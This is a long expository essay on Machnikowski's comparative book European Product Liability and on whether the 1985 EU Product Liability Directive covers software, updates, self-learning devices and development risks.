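# Piotr Machnikowski's European Product Liability (2016) and EU liability law for software and AI

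## The 1985 Directive and the book that examined it

*European Product Liability*, edited by Piotr Machnikowski and published by Intersentia in August 2016, is a comparative study of the law on defective products that runs to about 700 pages. Machnikowski is a professor of civil law at the University of Wrocław in Poland. He and his co-authors asked whether an EU law from 1985 could still protect people whom new technologies injure. That law, Council Directive 85/374/EEC (the 1985 Directive), imposes strict liability, which means that producers must pay for the harm their defective products cause even when nobody can show that they were careless.

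The question matters for artificial intelligence because a victim may be unable to find out whether a programmer was negligent, for example when a delivery robot knocks over a pedestrian or a car's software misreads a junction. A claim that does not require proof of negligence is then valuable, but whether the victim has one depends on what words such as "product" and "defect" cover. Machnikowski later joined the European Commission's expert group on liability and new technologies, according to the European Law Institute's *Piotr Machnikowski* profile. The EU has since adopted a new directive for products that reach the market after 9 December 2026.

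### How the 1985 Directive works

Lawyers long handled product injuries under the ordinary rules of contract and tort (the law of civil wrongs). American courts were the first to depart from this approach. Fairgrieve, Howells and colleagues (2017), in *Product Liability Directive*, the commentary that forms Part I of the book (chapters are dated by online release), trace the change from *MacPherson v Buick Motor Co* to *Greenman v Yuba Power Products* and the strict liability rule that then spread across the United States. Europe followed only late in the twentieth century, after mass product disasters had exposed the limits of its existing rules. The Commission published a proposal in 1976 and revised it in 1979, and the Council of the European Communities adopted *Council Directive 85/374/EEC* (1985) on 25 July 1985. According to its preamble, differing national rules distort competition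 and trade and leave consumers with unequal protection.

Suppose the handle of an electric kettle comes off while its owner is pouring, and boiling water burns her arm. Article 1 makes the producer liable for damage caused by a defect in its product. Under Article 4 the owner has to prove the damage, the defect and the causal link between them, but not that anyone at the factory was careless. The producer cannot avoid liability by showing that its quality control was excellent.

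The defect is harder to prove than the burn. Under Article 6 a product is defective if it lacks "the safety which a person is entitled to expect". The court considers all the relevant circumstances, including how the producer presented the product, what use was reasonably foreseeable and when the product went into circulation. Because the test concerns safety, a kettle is not defective just because it takes ten minutes to boil. Nor does it become defective merely because a better one comes out later. An owner who had put the kettle on a gas hob would also struggle to prove a defect, since the preamble excludes misuse that is unreasonable in the circumstances.

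Under Article 3 she can sue the manufacturer of the kettle, the maker of the faulty handle, the producer of a faulty raw material, a supermarket that put its own brand on the kettle, or the company that imported it into the Community. The shop that sold it is liable only if the producer cannot be identified and the shop does not tell her within a reasonable time who the producer or the shop's own supplier was. The same rule applies if an imported kettle does not name its importer, even if it names the foreign manufacturer. Where several of these companies are liable, Article 5 allows her to recover the full sum from any one of them. The producer still owes her the full sum if a third party helped to cause the accident, but her own fault can reduce or eliminate the award (Article 8). The producer cannot use small print to exclude its liability (Article 12).

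Article 9 covers death and personal injury. It covers damage to property only if the item is of a type ordinarily intended for private use and the victim used it mainly that way, and only above a threshold of 500 ECU, the accounting unit that preceded the euro. If the water also ruins a laptop, a student may therefore recover for it, but a freelance translator who works on hers all day may not. Damage to the kettle itself is never covered. Compensation for pain and suffering depends on national law.

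Then comes the producer's side. Article 7 contains six defences, and the producer has to prove the one it relies on:

- It did not put the product into circulation. A thief took the kettle from the warehouse, say, and sold it.
- The defect probably did not exist when the product went into circulation, or arose afterwards, perhaps because a repairer loosened the handle.
- It neither made the product for sale or another economic purpose nor made or distributed it in the course of business.
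- The defect results from compliance with mandatory rules of the public authorities.
- Scientific and technical knowledge at the time of circulation did not allow anyone to discover the defect. This is the development risk defence.
- As the maker of a component, it can trace the defect to the design of the finished product or to the manufacturer's instructions.

The development risk defence was contentious from the start. Article 15 let each member state deprive producers of it, and required the Council to decide, after ten years of experience, whether to repeal it. The University of Wrocław's *Podsumowanie międzynarodowego projektu badawczego*, an undated Polish summary of the research project behind the book, explains the other defences as, in effect, presumptions that the producer has to rebut. The law presumes that the producer put the product into circulation, that the defect was already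 there and that the producer was acting in the course of business.

The claim is also subject to two time limits. Article 10 gives the owner three years to sue from the day she knew, or should have known, of the damage, the defect and the producer's identity. Under Article 11, her rights lapse ten years after the producer put that particular kettle into circulation, unless she has already sued. If the kettle entered circulation in March 2015 and the handle failed in April 2025, she has no claim under the 1985 Directive, even though she could not have sued earlier. The drafters thought it unreasonable to hold producers liable indefinitely while products age and safety standards rise. Article 13 preserves any claim she has under ordinary national contract or tort law.

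All of this applies only to a "product", which Article 2 defines as any movable, even one built into another movable or into a building. Electricity also counts. The Council at first left out unprocessed farm products and game. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive 1999/34/EC* (1999) amended the text, and EUR-Lex's official summary, *Defective products*, now lists both as products. The definition does not mention software.

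### How the book came about, and how much of it is open to read

Poland's National Science Centre funded the research through its Harmonia grant competition, and Machnikowski led the project. He recruited the authors from two networks of legal scholars that he has belonged to. One, the European Group on Tort Law, had drafted a set of model rules called the Principles of European Tort Law, and had deliberately left product liability to the 1985 Directive. The other, the European Research Group on Existing EC Private Law, or Acquis Group, works on existing EU private law.

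The book has four parts. In Part I (pages 17 to 108), eight authors, including Machnikowski, comment on the 1985 Directive. Part II contains sixteen country reports. Ten cover states that were EU members at the time: Austria, the Czech Republic, Denmark, England and Wales (for the United Kingdom), France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Poland and Spain. The book includes Norway and Switzerland because their law largely follows the EU model, and Canada, Israel, South Africa and the United States because their law mostly developed outside it. The reports use common headings, including sources of law, the elements of liability, causality, defences, remedies, procedure and an assessment of the domestic law, so readers can compare countries. The reports vary in length; the Czech one is six pages and the Spanish one more than fifty.

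Michael Faure, a professor at Maastricht and Rotterdam, wrote Part III, *Economic Analysis of Product Liability* (2017). He applies the standard economic theory of liability to the 1985 Directive and asks how quickly rules should adapt to new technology to preserve producers' incentive to prevent accidents. He also asks whether Europe needs a common product liability law at all. Part IV is Machnikowski's Conclusions chapter (pages 669 to 705). In its last fifteen pages, he tests the 1985 Directive against the new technologies. Luke Nottage, who reviewed the book in the University of Sydney's *Comparing Consumer Product Safety Law for New Markets and Technologies*, suggests that readers who already know the field might begin there.

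Most of this text is behind a paywall. The front matter, including the table of contents and list of authors, is free to read, and Cambridge University Press's website shows the opening passages of chapters, including the Introduction, the commentary, Faure's analysis and the *Conclusions* (2017). A library catalogue also lists a 48-page version of Faure's chapter on SSRN, a repository for working papers. Beyond these openings, the public knows the Introduction, the country reports and the end of the Conclusions chapter mainly through Nottage's review, which gives page numbers, and later works that cite these parts.

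The Polish project summary fills much of the gap. Its first heading and opening paragraph correspond closely to those of the Conclusions chapter, and another heading is a near-exact Polish equivalent of the title Nottage quotes for the section on new technologies. The summary is therefore good evidence of what Machnikowski concluded, but weaker evidence of his English wording or of how much argument he gave for each point.

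### The end of wait-and-see

Machnikowski (2017) writes in *Introduction* that many modern systems of tort law took on their basic shape around 1900, and that later reforms responded more to social and economic change than to technology. Revolutions on the scale of steam power or electricity came roughly once a century, so twentieth-century legislators could take "a wait-and-see approach", letting a new phenomenon establish itself and thinking about it at length before acting. He expects that twenty-first-century legislators "will not have such comfort", because the technological revolution is now continuous.

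His example of the old method is product liability, and the timeline supports his point. Twelve years passed between the Commission's first proposal in 1976 and the 1988 deadline for putting the 1985 Directive into national law. Technology can change a lot in that time; the iPhone, for example, was not yet on sale twelve years before the book came out.

The claim that lawmakers could once wait without doing much harm is less well supported. According to Fairgrieve and colleagues, European lawyers began to look for a special regime only after mass disasters, so the people injured by those products bore the consequences of the delay. But acting early also has risks, which may be serious in the EU. According to the University of Wrocław summary, the 1985 Directive halted or greatly slowed the development of European product liability law, and fixed in place the views about safety and compensation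 that prevailed in the 1970s. Member states may not depart from such a directive on the points it regulates, and the EU rarely amends one, so a legislator's wrong guess about a new technology could remain in European law for decades.

Which technologies did Machnikowski have in mind? The Introduction's list (pages 3 to 8), as Nottage reports it, includes:

- mobile internet, cloud technology and the internet of things, meaning everyday objects such as household appliances with a network connection;
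- the automation of knowledge work, advanced robotics and autonomous vehicles;
- 3D printing and advanced materials, nanotechnology among them;
- next-generation genomics and regenerative medicine;
- energy storage, renewable energy and advanced oil and gas recovery.

The list has no separate entry for artificial intelligence, which fairly reflects how a private lawyer saw the subject in 2016. The nearest entries are the automation of knowledge work, robotics and autonomous vehicles.

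A version of the kettle with a wireless connection shows why such things are hard to fit within the 1985 Directive. One company builds the body, another writes the software inside it, and a third runs the cloud service that carries commands from the owner's phone. A software update disables the temperature cut-off, and the kitchen burns. The update arrived as data, and it is doubtful whether data is a movable under Article 2. The manufacturer can raise the defence under Article 7 that the kettle was sound when it entered circulation. The software company and the cloud operator may be neither producers nor importers nor suppliers within Article 3. The owner has to show under Article 4 which element failed, although she cannot inspect the system.

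Nottage's outline of the Introduction (pages 8 to 13) covers these difficulties and several more. New technologies often reach users as services or intellectual property, through global networks of suppliers. They can violate privacy without injuring anyone. For example, a kettle that reveals to strangers when its owner is away causes no loss that Article 9 recognises. The damage may also be catastrophic in scale, since a faulty update can reach every kettle of a model overnight, whereas a faulty handle affects one production batch.

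The Wrocław summary treats less of this as new. It says that only data supplied without a physical carrier differs in kind from older sources of danger, and even there lawyers had already argued over printed books containing harmful errors. Production by many independent firms and uncertainty about products are old phenomena that have intensified. Ordinary users can no longer understand how their devices work, and companies under competitive pressure release products before anyone knows their long-term effects. Victims outside the 1985 Directive could still seek a remedy under their own country's general liability rules, but the outcome would depend on where the harm occurred.

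## What the comparison of national laws showed

Specialists in each legal system wrote the sixteen country reports. The contents page of Machnikowski's volume lists twelve European systems and four from outside Europe. (In his review for the *Journal of European Tort Law*, Luke Nottage gives the number outside Europe as five but names only four.) The European reports cover the Roman, German, common law and Nordic traditions, though only the Czech Republic and Poland represent the states that joined the EU from 2004 onwards. Because ten of the sixteen systems had to adopt the same directive, readers can compare how the same rules work in different legal systems.

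### What victims could claim before 1985

Strict liability for products was new to most of Europe in 1985, but in *Conclusions*, Machnikowski finds that every system in the book already gave victims some legal ground for compensation. Fault was the main basis of tort liability in nine of the European systems, although many courts had made fault easier to prove. Some presumed fault or inferred it from the damage, and some treated merely marketing a dangerous product as a wrong. Norway and probably Switzerland had liability without fault, and Spain had both fault-based liability and liability without fault.

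How much this helped a victim depended on the country. If the handle of the kettle had come off in England in 1980, its owner could have sued the manufacturer under *Donoghue v Stevenson*, the 1932 decision about a bottle of ginger beer. But she would have had to prove negligence, which was harder the better the factory's procedures were. *England And Wales* (Oliphant and Wilcox, 2017) illustrates this with a later case about a bottle of lemonade that contained 38 grains of carbolic acid. The manufacturer won because it had a "fool-proof method" of washing and filling bottles and supervised it properly.

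In Germany the manufacturer would have had to prove that it was not at fault. *Germany* (Magnus 2017) traces this rule to a 1968 case in which more than 4,000 chickens died after a vet vaccinated them against fowl pest with a serum that contained active viruses. The farmer had no contract with the pharmaceutical company and could not show what had gone wrong in its plant. The Federal Supreme Court reversed the burden of proof because the manufacturer organises production and is closer to the facts. According to the encyclopedia entry *Product Liability* (Max-EuP 2012), the court also remarked that only an expert can understand and control modern production processes. This reasoning applies to software at least as well as to vaccines.

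Under French law, a person injured by a defective kettle had a stronger claim if she had bought it herself. Borghetti (2017), in *France*, explains how the courts adapted the latent defects guarantee, a rule of Roman origin about goods of poor quality. The Civil Code allowed damages for injury only if the seller had known of the defect. In the 1960s the Cour de cassation, France's highest civil court, decided to treat professional sellers as having known, even if they could prove otherwise. A buyer could therefore recover even for a defect that nobody could have found, but a guest who burned her arm could not use the guarantee. Machnikowski's list of fault systems includes France because it concerns tort, but French buyers already had something close to strict liability in contract.

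Italian buyers were worse off under sales law. Giovanni Comandé's chapter *Italy* (2016) explains that they could claim only against their own seller and within a short period. The seller could avoid liability by showing that it was not at fault, which was easy for a shop that sold packaged goods. Scholars and courts then tried to extend tort law to cover the manufacturer.

Austrian victims had the weakest position of all. Koch (2017), in *Austria*, cites a Civil Code provision that makes an employer liable in tort for its staff only if they were habitually unfit for the task or the employer knew they were dangerous. If a normally competent worker had fitted the handle badly, the kettle company would not have been liable. Koch concludes that tort claims against any producer with employees were almost impossible in practice, unless the producer had itself broken a duty, for example by failing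 to warn of a known risk. Machnikowski notes a limit on employers' liability in Germany too.

In Norway, by contrast, legal writers accepted that an older doctrine of strict liability for dangerous things also covered products, according to Askeland's *Norway* (2017). The doctrine applied to risks that were "typical, continuous and extraordinary". A European rule of strict liability therefore stood to add far more protection in Austria than in Norway.

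### What the Court of Justice left to national law

Most of these older rules survived. Article 13 of the 1985 Directive preserves the victim's other rights, and national legislators generally kept their existing rules when they introduced the new liability. Danish lawmakers added it "on top" of the judge-made rules to change as little as possible, according to Holle and Møgelvang-Hansen (2017), in *Denmark*. German courts still apply the rule from the fowl pest case alongside the Product Liability Act of 1989. Poland gave the new regime its own title in the Civil Code, but most of the general rules on compensation apply to it, as Bagińska (2017), in *Poland*, explains. The Dutch legislature, however, amended an existing liability for dangerous equipment to exclude most damage covered by the new rules, according to Keirse (2017), in *The Netherlands*.

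On 25 April 2002 the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, ruled in three judgments that member states largely could not give victims more than the Directive did.

France had made suppliers liable on the same terms as producers. Greece had left out the 500 ECU threshold for property damage because its government considered it incompatible with the national principle of full compensation. The European Court of Justice ruled against both countries. Seuba (2002) observes that it ruled against France even though the French rule increased consumer protection. In the Greek case, the European Court of Justice (2002) held that a state's discretion over product liability is "entirely determined by the Directive itself". The Treaty's article on consumer protection does not allow member states to depart from existing directives, because it only instructs the Community about its future policy. In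 *Commission of the European Communities v French Republic* (2002), the Court added that the Treaty article on which the Council had based the Directive left states no power to keep or introduce different rules.

The third case, *González Sánchez*, came from Spain and concerned Article 13. The liability rules for defective products in a 1984 Spanish consumer statute gave victims more protection than the Directive did. Martín-Casals and Solé-Feliu (2017), in *Spain*, explain that claimants could no longer use those rules once the Directive was in force, although they could still bring contract and ordinary tort claims. Bandon-Tourret and Clarac (2026), in *Product Liability and Safety*, cite the paragraph of the judgment that allows claims on "different grounds, such as liability for latent defects or fault". They also report a French ruling that applies it, under which a victim may sue for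 fault if, for instance, the producer knowingly left a dangerous product in circulation.

The kettle's owner can still sue the manufacturer for ignoring many complaints about loose handles, but her government cannot create a second general regime that makes producers liable for defects as such. This distinction produces some odd results. France, for example, could not make every shop liable under the Directive's scheme, yet it could keep a sales guarantee that makes professional sellers liable even for defects that were impossible to discover.

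In a later article, *Taking EU Product Liability Law Seriously*, Borghetti (2023) finds these rulings hard to fault technically, because Article 15 lets states deviate only on listed points and the Treaty as it stood in 1985 contained no power to legislate for consumer protection. But the Court had to rank two aims of the Directive, and it put the common market above consumer protection. A few years after these rulings, the Court found that parts of the Danish legislation were also too generous.

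The Directive fully harmonises only a narrow area, as Borghetti notes, citing Machnikowski's closing chapter. States could choose whether to allow the development risk defence, and several types of damage fall outside the Directive. This combination was awkward for new technology because a government could not extend the Directive's ten-year period for claims about networked appliances, even if it thought the period too short, while a victim's other claims still varied from country to country.

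### How often people sue, and why

According to the publisher's description of Machnikowski's book, the practical significance of product liability "differs widely" between member states. Nottage roughly rated each country by its amount of litigation and case law, relying mainly on the contributors' assessments of their domestic law and their sections on procedure and alternative remedies. He found very extensive litigation in Austria, France, Germany and the United States, and extensive litigation in Denmark, England, Italy, the Netherlands, Norway, Canada and Israel. Lawsuits reportedly remain rare in the Czech Republic, Poland, Spain, Switzerland and South Africa.

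Nottage lists the various explanations given in the country reports. In England, evidence is expensive to obtain, but some lawyers will work for contingency fees, which clients owe only if they win. French victims can link a civil claim to criminal proceedings, which makes proof easier. For example, the owner of the kettle might not have to pay an engineer if the prosecution had already commissioned a report on the handle.

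In Germany, few people sued under the Product Liability Act until after 2002, when the legislature allowed claims for pain and suffering. Before then, someone with a burned arm, modest medical bills and a great deal of pain had little reason to use the Act. In Denmark, social welfare and insurance schemes provide some of the compensation that victims would otherwise sue for. The Norwegian report mentions effective safety regulation, which keeps harmful products off the market.

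The difficulties in Poland are mostly procedural. Legal aid is limited, lawyers' fees vary, cases are long and complex, courts have problems with expert evidence, and the standard of proof is unclear. The loser also pays the winner's costs, so for a claimant with a small burn, the risk of paying the manufacturer's lawyers could easily outweigh the compensation.

Other reports describe alternatives to suing under product liability law. In Israel, a no-fault scheme covers people injured by cars and rules out claims for vehicle defects. Suing a doctor or an employer there is often easier than suing a manufacturer. Canadians may have claims against regulators. Italians often prefer a familiar negligence provision of their Civil Code that reverses the burden of proof. In the Netherlands, the law is predictable enough to encourage settlements, and customers who get a phone with a service contract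 can complain to the service provider.

Nottage takes these findings as support for a view comparative lawyers already held, that the number of people who sue depends mainly on factors other than the substantive rules, even when those rules change from negligence to strict liability. The European comparison supports him well. Austria and Poland apply the same Directive, and the Court of Justice has forbidden both to alter its terms, yet he puts them at opposite ends of his scale. He also cites five Southeast Asian countries that adopted similar product liability laws. Almost nobody sued except in Thailand, which had at the same time made it easier for consumers to bring claims in the ordinary courts.

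The proposition needs narrowing. Germany's change in 2002 concerned what a victim can recover, which is a matter of liability law, not procedure. Italy's reversed burden of proof is also largely a liability rule. Austria, where Koch found that tort claims against companies were almost impossible before strict liability, is now among the countries with the most cases, perhaps because the new law gave victims something they had lacked. The reports support a more modest conclusion, that the Directive's wording alone is a poor guide to whether people will use it. Its appeal depends on what else national law offers, what a claim costs and how much the victim can recover.

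Even this rests on expert description, not a count of cases. Nottage calls his appraisal rough and does not adjust it for population. Poland's regime dates only from July 2000, so its courts had less time to build up case law. The Spanish report has no concluding assessment, so Spain's rating is less secure than the others. The amount of case law is also an ambiguous measure, because a country where companies settle good claims promptly will have few judgments. The Danish and Norwegian ratings are higher than one would expect from the reasons given.

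The ratings should also be read alongside other accounts of the Directive's use. Best's *A Comparison of Civil Liability for Defective Products* (2002) reported that until recently there had been few decided cases in the United Kingdom or beyond. Borghetti says much the same of the 1990s and early 2000s, and in 2023 he still thought that national decisions applying the regime were quite few, though increasing in most member states. *Relevance of Risk-benefit for Assessing Defectiveness of a Product*, a later study that Machnikowski wrote with Santos Silva, Fairgrieve and others, refers to a growing body of case law on defects. These accounts are compatible with Nottage's if much of the litigation he found proceeds under older national rules, as it did in Germany.

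### Whether Europe needs a common law

If the Directive settles so little in practice, its value as a common European law is open to doubt. Michael Faure raises this issue in *Economic Analysis of Product Liability*, using the economics of federalism, the study of which level of government should make which rules. He also points to empirical research on whether product liability has made products safer and compensated victims adequately. American writers had long worried about the opposite danger, that a "crushing liability" would ruin industry.

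Borghetti makes the sceptical case in detail. When a product causes injury, EU rules normally apply the law of the country where the victim lives, where the product was marketed or where the damage occurred. A Polish and a German company that sell kettles in France therefore face the same French law, and neither gains an advantage from its home country's law. Liability is also a distant and uncertain cost, and few managers will give it much weight when deciding whether to launch a product. He thinks the American alarm of the 1980s was short-lived and possibly exaggerated. He attributes the greater incentive to sue in the United States to limited social security, class actions, punitive damages and contingency fees.

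This is a strong objection to the claim that the common market required the Directive, but a weaker one to strict liability itself, which gave Austrian victims a claim they could hardly have brought before. Austria could in principle have legislated alone, but the prospect of a European law discouraged at least one country from doing so. According to Keirse, a Dutch draft code of 1961 contained a product liability provision, but the legislator withdrew it in 1976 to wait for the European rules, which arrived nine years later.

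### What the reports leave out

Nottage recommends the book highly, with few complaints. He reasonably wanted an index in a 700-page reference work, although the common headings partly make up for its absence. He suggests that a second edition might cover more of Europe and the Asian countries that have adopted similar laws, often with changes that favour claimants.

Machnikowski's other reservation is that most country reports contain little about how the Directive would apply to new technologies, especially where there is hardly any case law to work from. He names Koch's report on Austria as the exception. This reservation matters more because the book has "New Technologies" in its subtitle. He had sixteen accounts of how courts and legislators had dealt with ordinary products, but few national findings about software or robots, so his closing analysis of them probably relies more on his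 own reading of the Directive than on the comparison.

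## Software, defect and development risks

Machnikowski's closing analysis of new technologies covers five parts of the 1985 Directive. Nottage lists them as the meanings of "product" and "defect", development risks, liability for composite products, and time limits. Machnikowski returned to most of these in 2024, when he asked whether the Principles of European Tort Law could help victims whom the Directive leaves without a claim. By then he had served on the Commission's expert group and studied its proposal for a new directive, so his 2024 views may go further than his 2016 ones.

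### Whether software is a product

Article 2 covers movables and electricity, and a downloaded program is neither. Felix Winter, writing for the Society for Computers and Law, reports that under the prevailing opinion in Europe, a program on a disc is a product but the same program sent over the internet is not, because it has no physical form. Winter calls this arbitrary. His example of a faulty app for insulin therapy supports this, since a wrong dose is just as dangerous however the patient obtained the app.

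The mention of electricity has been used to argue both for and against treating software as a product. The World Law Group's *Germany: The New Product Liability Directive* sets out the argument that the drafters, by naming one intangible thing, excluded all others. Liivak (2018), in *Liability of a Manufacturer of Fully Autonomous and Connected Vehicles*, argues that software is like electricity because it is intangible, reaches users through physical equipment and makes that equipment work. Software also needs a disk, chip or other carrier to exist. Some lawyers wanted to treat software built into a device differently from mass-produced software that people install separately. Liivak objects that a manufacturer could then escape liability by choosing a different format.

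Estonia's Law of Obligations Act lists computer software as a product in the provision that puts Article 2 into national law. This is limited evidence that the Directive itself covers software, because the Directive restricts states only within the area it regulates, and Estonia may have added a national rule for something outside that area. Liivak expected that the Court of Justice or the EU legislature would have to decide the question. In 2024, Machnikowski saw little room for treating intangible goods as products under the old definition. The 2024 Directive expressly lists software, as the European Law Institute's *Liability for Defective Software Under the New EU Product Liability Regime* explains.

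In *Increasing Systemic Legal Risks in the EU*, a paper for the think tank ECIPE on the Commission's 2022 proposal, Bauer and Sisto object to treating stand-alone software as a product because it "cannot physically act upon any person or property". An example Machnikowski gave in 2024 suggests that software can damage property. A woman buys and downloads a game, a bug makes her graphics card overheat, and the computer breaks. She has no claim under the 1985 Directive because the game is not a product. Even if it were, Article 9 would not cover the computer if she used it mainly to write research papers.

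A video game can do no damage without a graphics card, but a faulty kettle handle can't do damage without a kettle either, so needing other hardware is not a reason to exempt software from strict liability. Bauer and Sisto partly accept this, since they would allow strict liability for critical applications that can cause consumers serious harm.

Their argument about cost is better. Developers often cannot control how others use their code, and an insurer cannot foresee every use of a general-purpose program such as a word processor. They cite a rough Commission estimate that firms' liability premiums would rise by 25% on average, but that figure also reflects wider categories of damage and easier proof, so it does not isolate the cost of including software. The 1985 Directive would also exclude many of the claims they fear. If a payroll program miscalculates wages, the employer loses money,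 but the error injures nobody and damages no private property. Their worry is more justified under the 2022 proposal, which added lost data and psychological harm.

### What safety people may expect

Machnikowski noted in 2024 that the wording of Article 6 allows a court either to find out what safety people actually expect or to decide what they may legitimately expect. Santos Silva and colleagues, including Machnikowski, compared thirteen legal systems and found that Austria, Germany, Poland and the Netherlands use an objective standard, while Norway, Denmark and Sweden assess expectations concretely.

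Their case against relying on actual expectations is strong. Doing so would make the word "entitled" in Article 6 redundant, require someone to prove what a whole community believes, and tie a producer's liability to beliefs that may be unrealistic. They observe that self-driving cars have few accidents for the distance they travel, yet people treat those accidents as proof that the cars are unsafe. They suspect that the public expects digital technology to be perfectly safe, although they know of no research on this. Basing liability on that expectation, they argue, would slow development or, more likely, give consumers in the EU worse access to modern products.

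Liivak arrives at almost the same standard by asking what people may legitimately expect. Passengers trust a self-driving car with their lives, so road users may reasonably expect its software to have a failure rate close to zero. The manufacturer cannot rely on developers' view that bug-free software is impossible. The standard is less harsh than it sounds, because a bug that never affects safety is not a defect under Article 6. But "close to zero" needs a point of comparison. Even if the cars crashed a tenth as often as human drivers, a court would have to decide which crashes revealed a defect.

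One way to decide whether a design is defective is to weigh its costs against its benefits. Whether the Directive permits this is controversial, and Santos Silva and colleagues cite page 695 of Machnikowski's Conclusions chapter on the point. Opponents say that weighing them brings back the question of whether the producer behaved reasonably, which strict liability is supposed to avoid, and gives producers a defence that Article 7 does not list. They add that a producer that can predict the rate of harm statistically can insure against it or raise the product's price. Supporters reply that judging a design seems to involve some weighing of this kind, and that regulators already approve medicines this way.

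The American test for design defects compares the extra safety of an alternative design with its cost. Santos Silva and colleagues doubt that this fits the Directive's aim of sharing risks fairly. They are more favourable to comparing a product's overall benefits with its overall risks, because the public, including potential victims, shares in the benefits. Under that approach, people might have to tolerate some unavoidable risk from a medical device but could expect complete safety from a toy. Izquierdo Grau (2024) reports in *The Development Risks Defence in the Digital Age* that some writers prefer the American test for AI because users' expectations of such systems may be illusory. The American test gives a court something more concrete to measure, but the first company to sell a technology may have no rival design to compare with its own.

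In *Boston Scientific* (2015), the Court of Justice held that if devices of one model have a potential defect, all of them may count as defective without proof that a particular one is faulty. According to EU Law Radar's *Case C-503/13, Boston Scientific Medizintechnik GmbH*, doctors had fitted two patients in Germany with a type of pacemaker that proved to have a significantly increased risk of premature failure, and a health insurer wanted the manufacturer to pay for replacing the devices. The manufacturer also has to pay for a replacement where this is necessary to restore the safety that people may expect, as A&L Goodbody's *European Court ruling extends liability of manufacturers for defective medical devices* explains.

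Commentators disagree about how far the ruling reaches beyond pacemakers. The barrister Lawrence West (2015), in *Defective Products*, limits it to products with peculiar functions, vulnerable users and an abnormally high potential for damage. Liivak thinks self-driving cars qualify, because their passengers are vulnerable too. If he is right, an injured passenger could rely on a known fault in the model without showing that her own car's software had it, though she would still have to prove that the fault caused the crash. The ruling would do less for owners who want a repair before anyone is hurt, because Article 9 excludes damage to the product itself. Correcting a car's software is a repair to the product, whereas replacing a pacemaker requires surgery on the patient.

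### The alarm that worked when it left the factory

In 2024, Machnikowski gave the example of a burglar alarm whose manufacturer sends out an update to its firmware, the software that runs the device. An error in the update switches the alarm off, and burglars rob the house. The homeowner can prove all of this and still lose, because the alarm had no defect when it left the factory. This gives the manufacturer a defence under Article 7, even though it kept control of the alarm and caused the fault itself.

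To get round the defence, the homeowner's lawyer could argue that the update is itself a product and was already defective when the manufacturer released it. This works only if a download can be a product, which is difficult to establish under Article 2. Liivak would treat the update as an inseparable part of the device, which brings it within the Directive but leaves open when the updated alarm went into circulation. The lawyer could also argue that the alarm was unsafe from the start, because a well-designed one would have kept working, or sounded a warning, when an update failed. A court might accept this, but only after hearing expert evidence about the design. Even if it did, Article 9 refers to damage to property or its destruction. The theft of a television is neither, so the homeowner might recover only for a broken door.

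Machnikowski also asked whether the Principles of European Tort Law would help. One of their rules makes a business liable for harm from a defect in its output unless it proves that it met the required standard of conduct. The rule covers software and services, and a court could apply it to faults that arise after sale. But the homeowner would still have to prove the defect, and the manufacturer could avoid liability by showing that it had tested the update with proper care, even if nobody ever discovered the cause of the error. Machnikowski concluded that such victims need a strict liability rule.

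The owner of a hacked computer also has to show what level of cybersecurity people could expect when the software reached the market. Liivak compares a hackable car to one with a door lock that a thief can pick, which nobody would call defective, but adds that a software flaw could kill people on a far larger scale. BEUC's *Product Liability 2.0* (2020), a position paper from the European consumer organisations' umbrella group, proposes that a product should count as defective if it has cybersecurity failures, or if it harms someone because the producer did not supply an update. This would make claims like the computer owner's much easier.

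### Defects that nobody could have discovered

Izquierdo Grau traces the development risk defence to thalidomide, a drug sold in Germany from 1957 that caused malformations in 4,000 babies there. He describes the defence as a reaction that limited drug companies' liability. That reaction is strange, because by his account the manufacturer had run no clinical trials. Germany itself responded with a Medicines Act in 1976 that made manufacturers liable for development risks. Under the 1985 Directive, only Finland and Luxembourg excluded the defence for every type of product.

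The development risks defence is hard to establish. The leading case is the European Court of Justice's *Commission of the European Communities v United Kingdom* (1997), in which the Commission unsuccessfully challenged the British version of the defence. Liivak explains that the court considers the most advanced scientific and technical knowledge at the time of circulation and presumes that the producer had it, regardless of industry practice or what the producer actually knew. The Advocate General, who advises the Court, would not let the producer rely on majority opinion either, so one isolated warning can defeat the defence.

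But that knowledge must have been accessible. The Advocate General considered where a study appeared, in what language and how widely the journal circulated. A warning in a leading international journal would therefore count against the alarm company, while one in an obscure local journal might not. Izquierdo Grau thinks machine translation and AI have made it harder to claim ignorance.

In 2024 Machnikowski thought the development risk defence still played no significant role, but he feared that producers might come to rely on it because they now develop and release products quickly, change them after sale, and sell some that learn from data. Suppose a household robot is safe when it goes on sale but learns from one family's habits to move in a way that trips a child. The manufacturer could argue that nobody could have discovered this risk beforehand. Machnikowski wanted the law to exclude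 the defence where a product becomes unsafe through learning or through data it acquires in use.

Under the existing wording, the outcome may depend on whether the court describes the defect as the particular movement that tripped the child or as a learning system that can pick up dangerous movements. Perhaps nobody could have foreseen that movement, but engineers knew about the general risk all along. Izquierdo Grau takes the broader view, arguing that unpredictability is an inherent and therefore known risk of AI. Liivak suggests that a car that causes damage by acting unforeseeably may have a defective design for that reason alone. The broader description seems preferable, because the narrower one would make the defence most useful to the producers that understood their own systems least.

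Liivak thinks security flaws are a better case for the development risks defence. His example is WPA2, the most common Wi-Fi security protocol, in which researchers found a fundamental vulnerability in 2017. But the defence should fail if the researchers used methods that were already available when a router went on sale, because the state of knowledge at that time allowed someone to find the flaw, even if nobody did for years.

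Supporters of the development risk defence appeal to innovation and insurance. Liivak reports that it is meant to encourage companies to spend on research and development instead of insurance, and to protect them from risks that nobody can quantify. Bauer and Sisto make a similar argument against strict liability for software in general, predicting that some companies would leave the EU market. BEUC replies that industry warned of soaring premiums as early as 1985 and that there is no evidence of this happening. That reply is weak because most states kept the defence, so evidence would have to come from places that abolished it, and Finland and Luxembourg are small markets. BEUC argues more convincingly that producers can still change many digital goods after sale, so it is hard to justify leaving the victim to pay because a flaw was undetectable on the first day.

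Izquierdo Grau would abolish the development risks defence for products that contain AI, or interpret it very narrowly, but keep it for medicines and food. Spanish law does almost the opposite, excluding the defence only for medicines and food. His own analysis also makes abolition look less urgent. He argues that producers of digital goods will find the defence extremely difficult to use, partly because they can issue updates and will be able to consult a European database of known vulnerabilities. If he is right, keeping the defence would defeat few claims, though victims might still have to spend time and money on experts to overcome it.

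### Several makers and a ten-year limit

A homeowner might buy a connected smoke detector from one company, a control hub from another and a router from a third. Suppose the connection then drops, no warning reaches her phone, and a fire spreads. If one company had sold the system as a single product, it would be liable for a defect in any component. Because she put the system together herself, each device is a finished product with its own producer, and she has to prove which one was defective. Machnikowski wrote in 2024 that collecting such evidence can be virtually impossible, or very slow and costly. Proof is also a problem for non-digital products. BEUC cites a 2018 evaluation in which difficulties in proving the defect and its link with the damage accounted for 53% of rejected claims.

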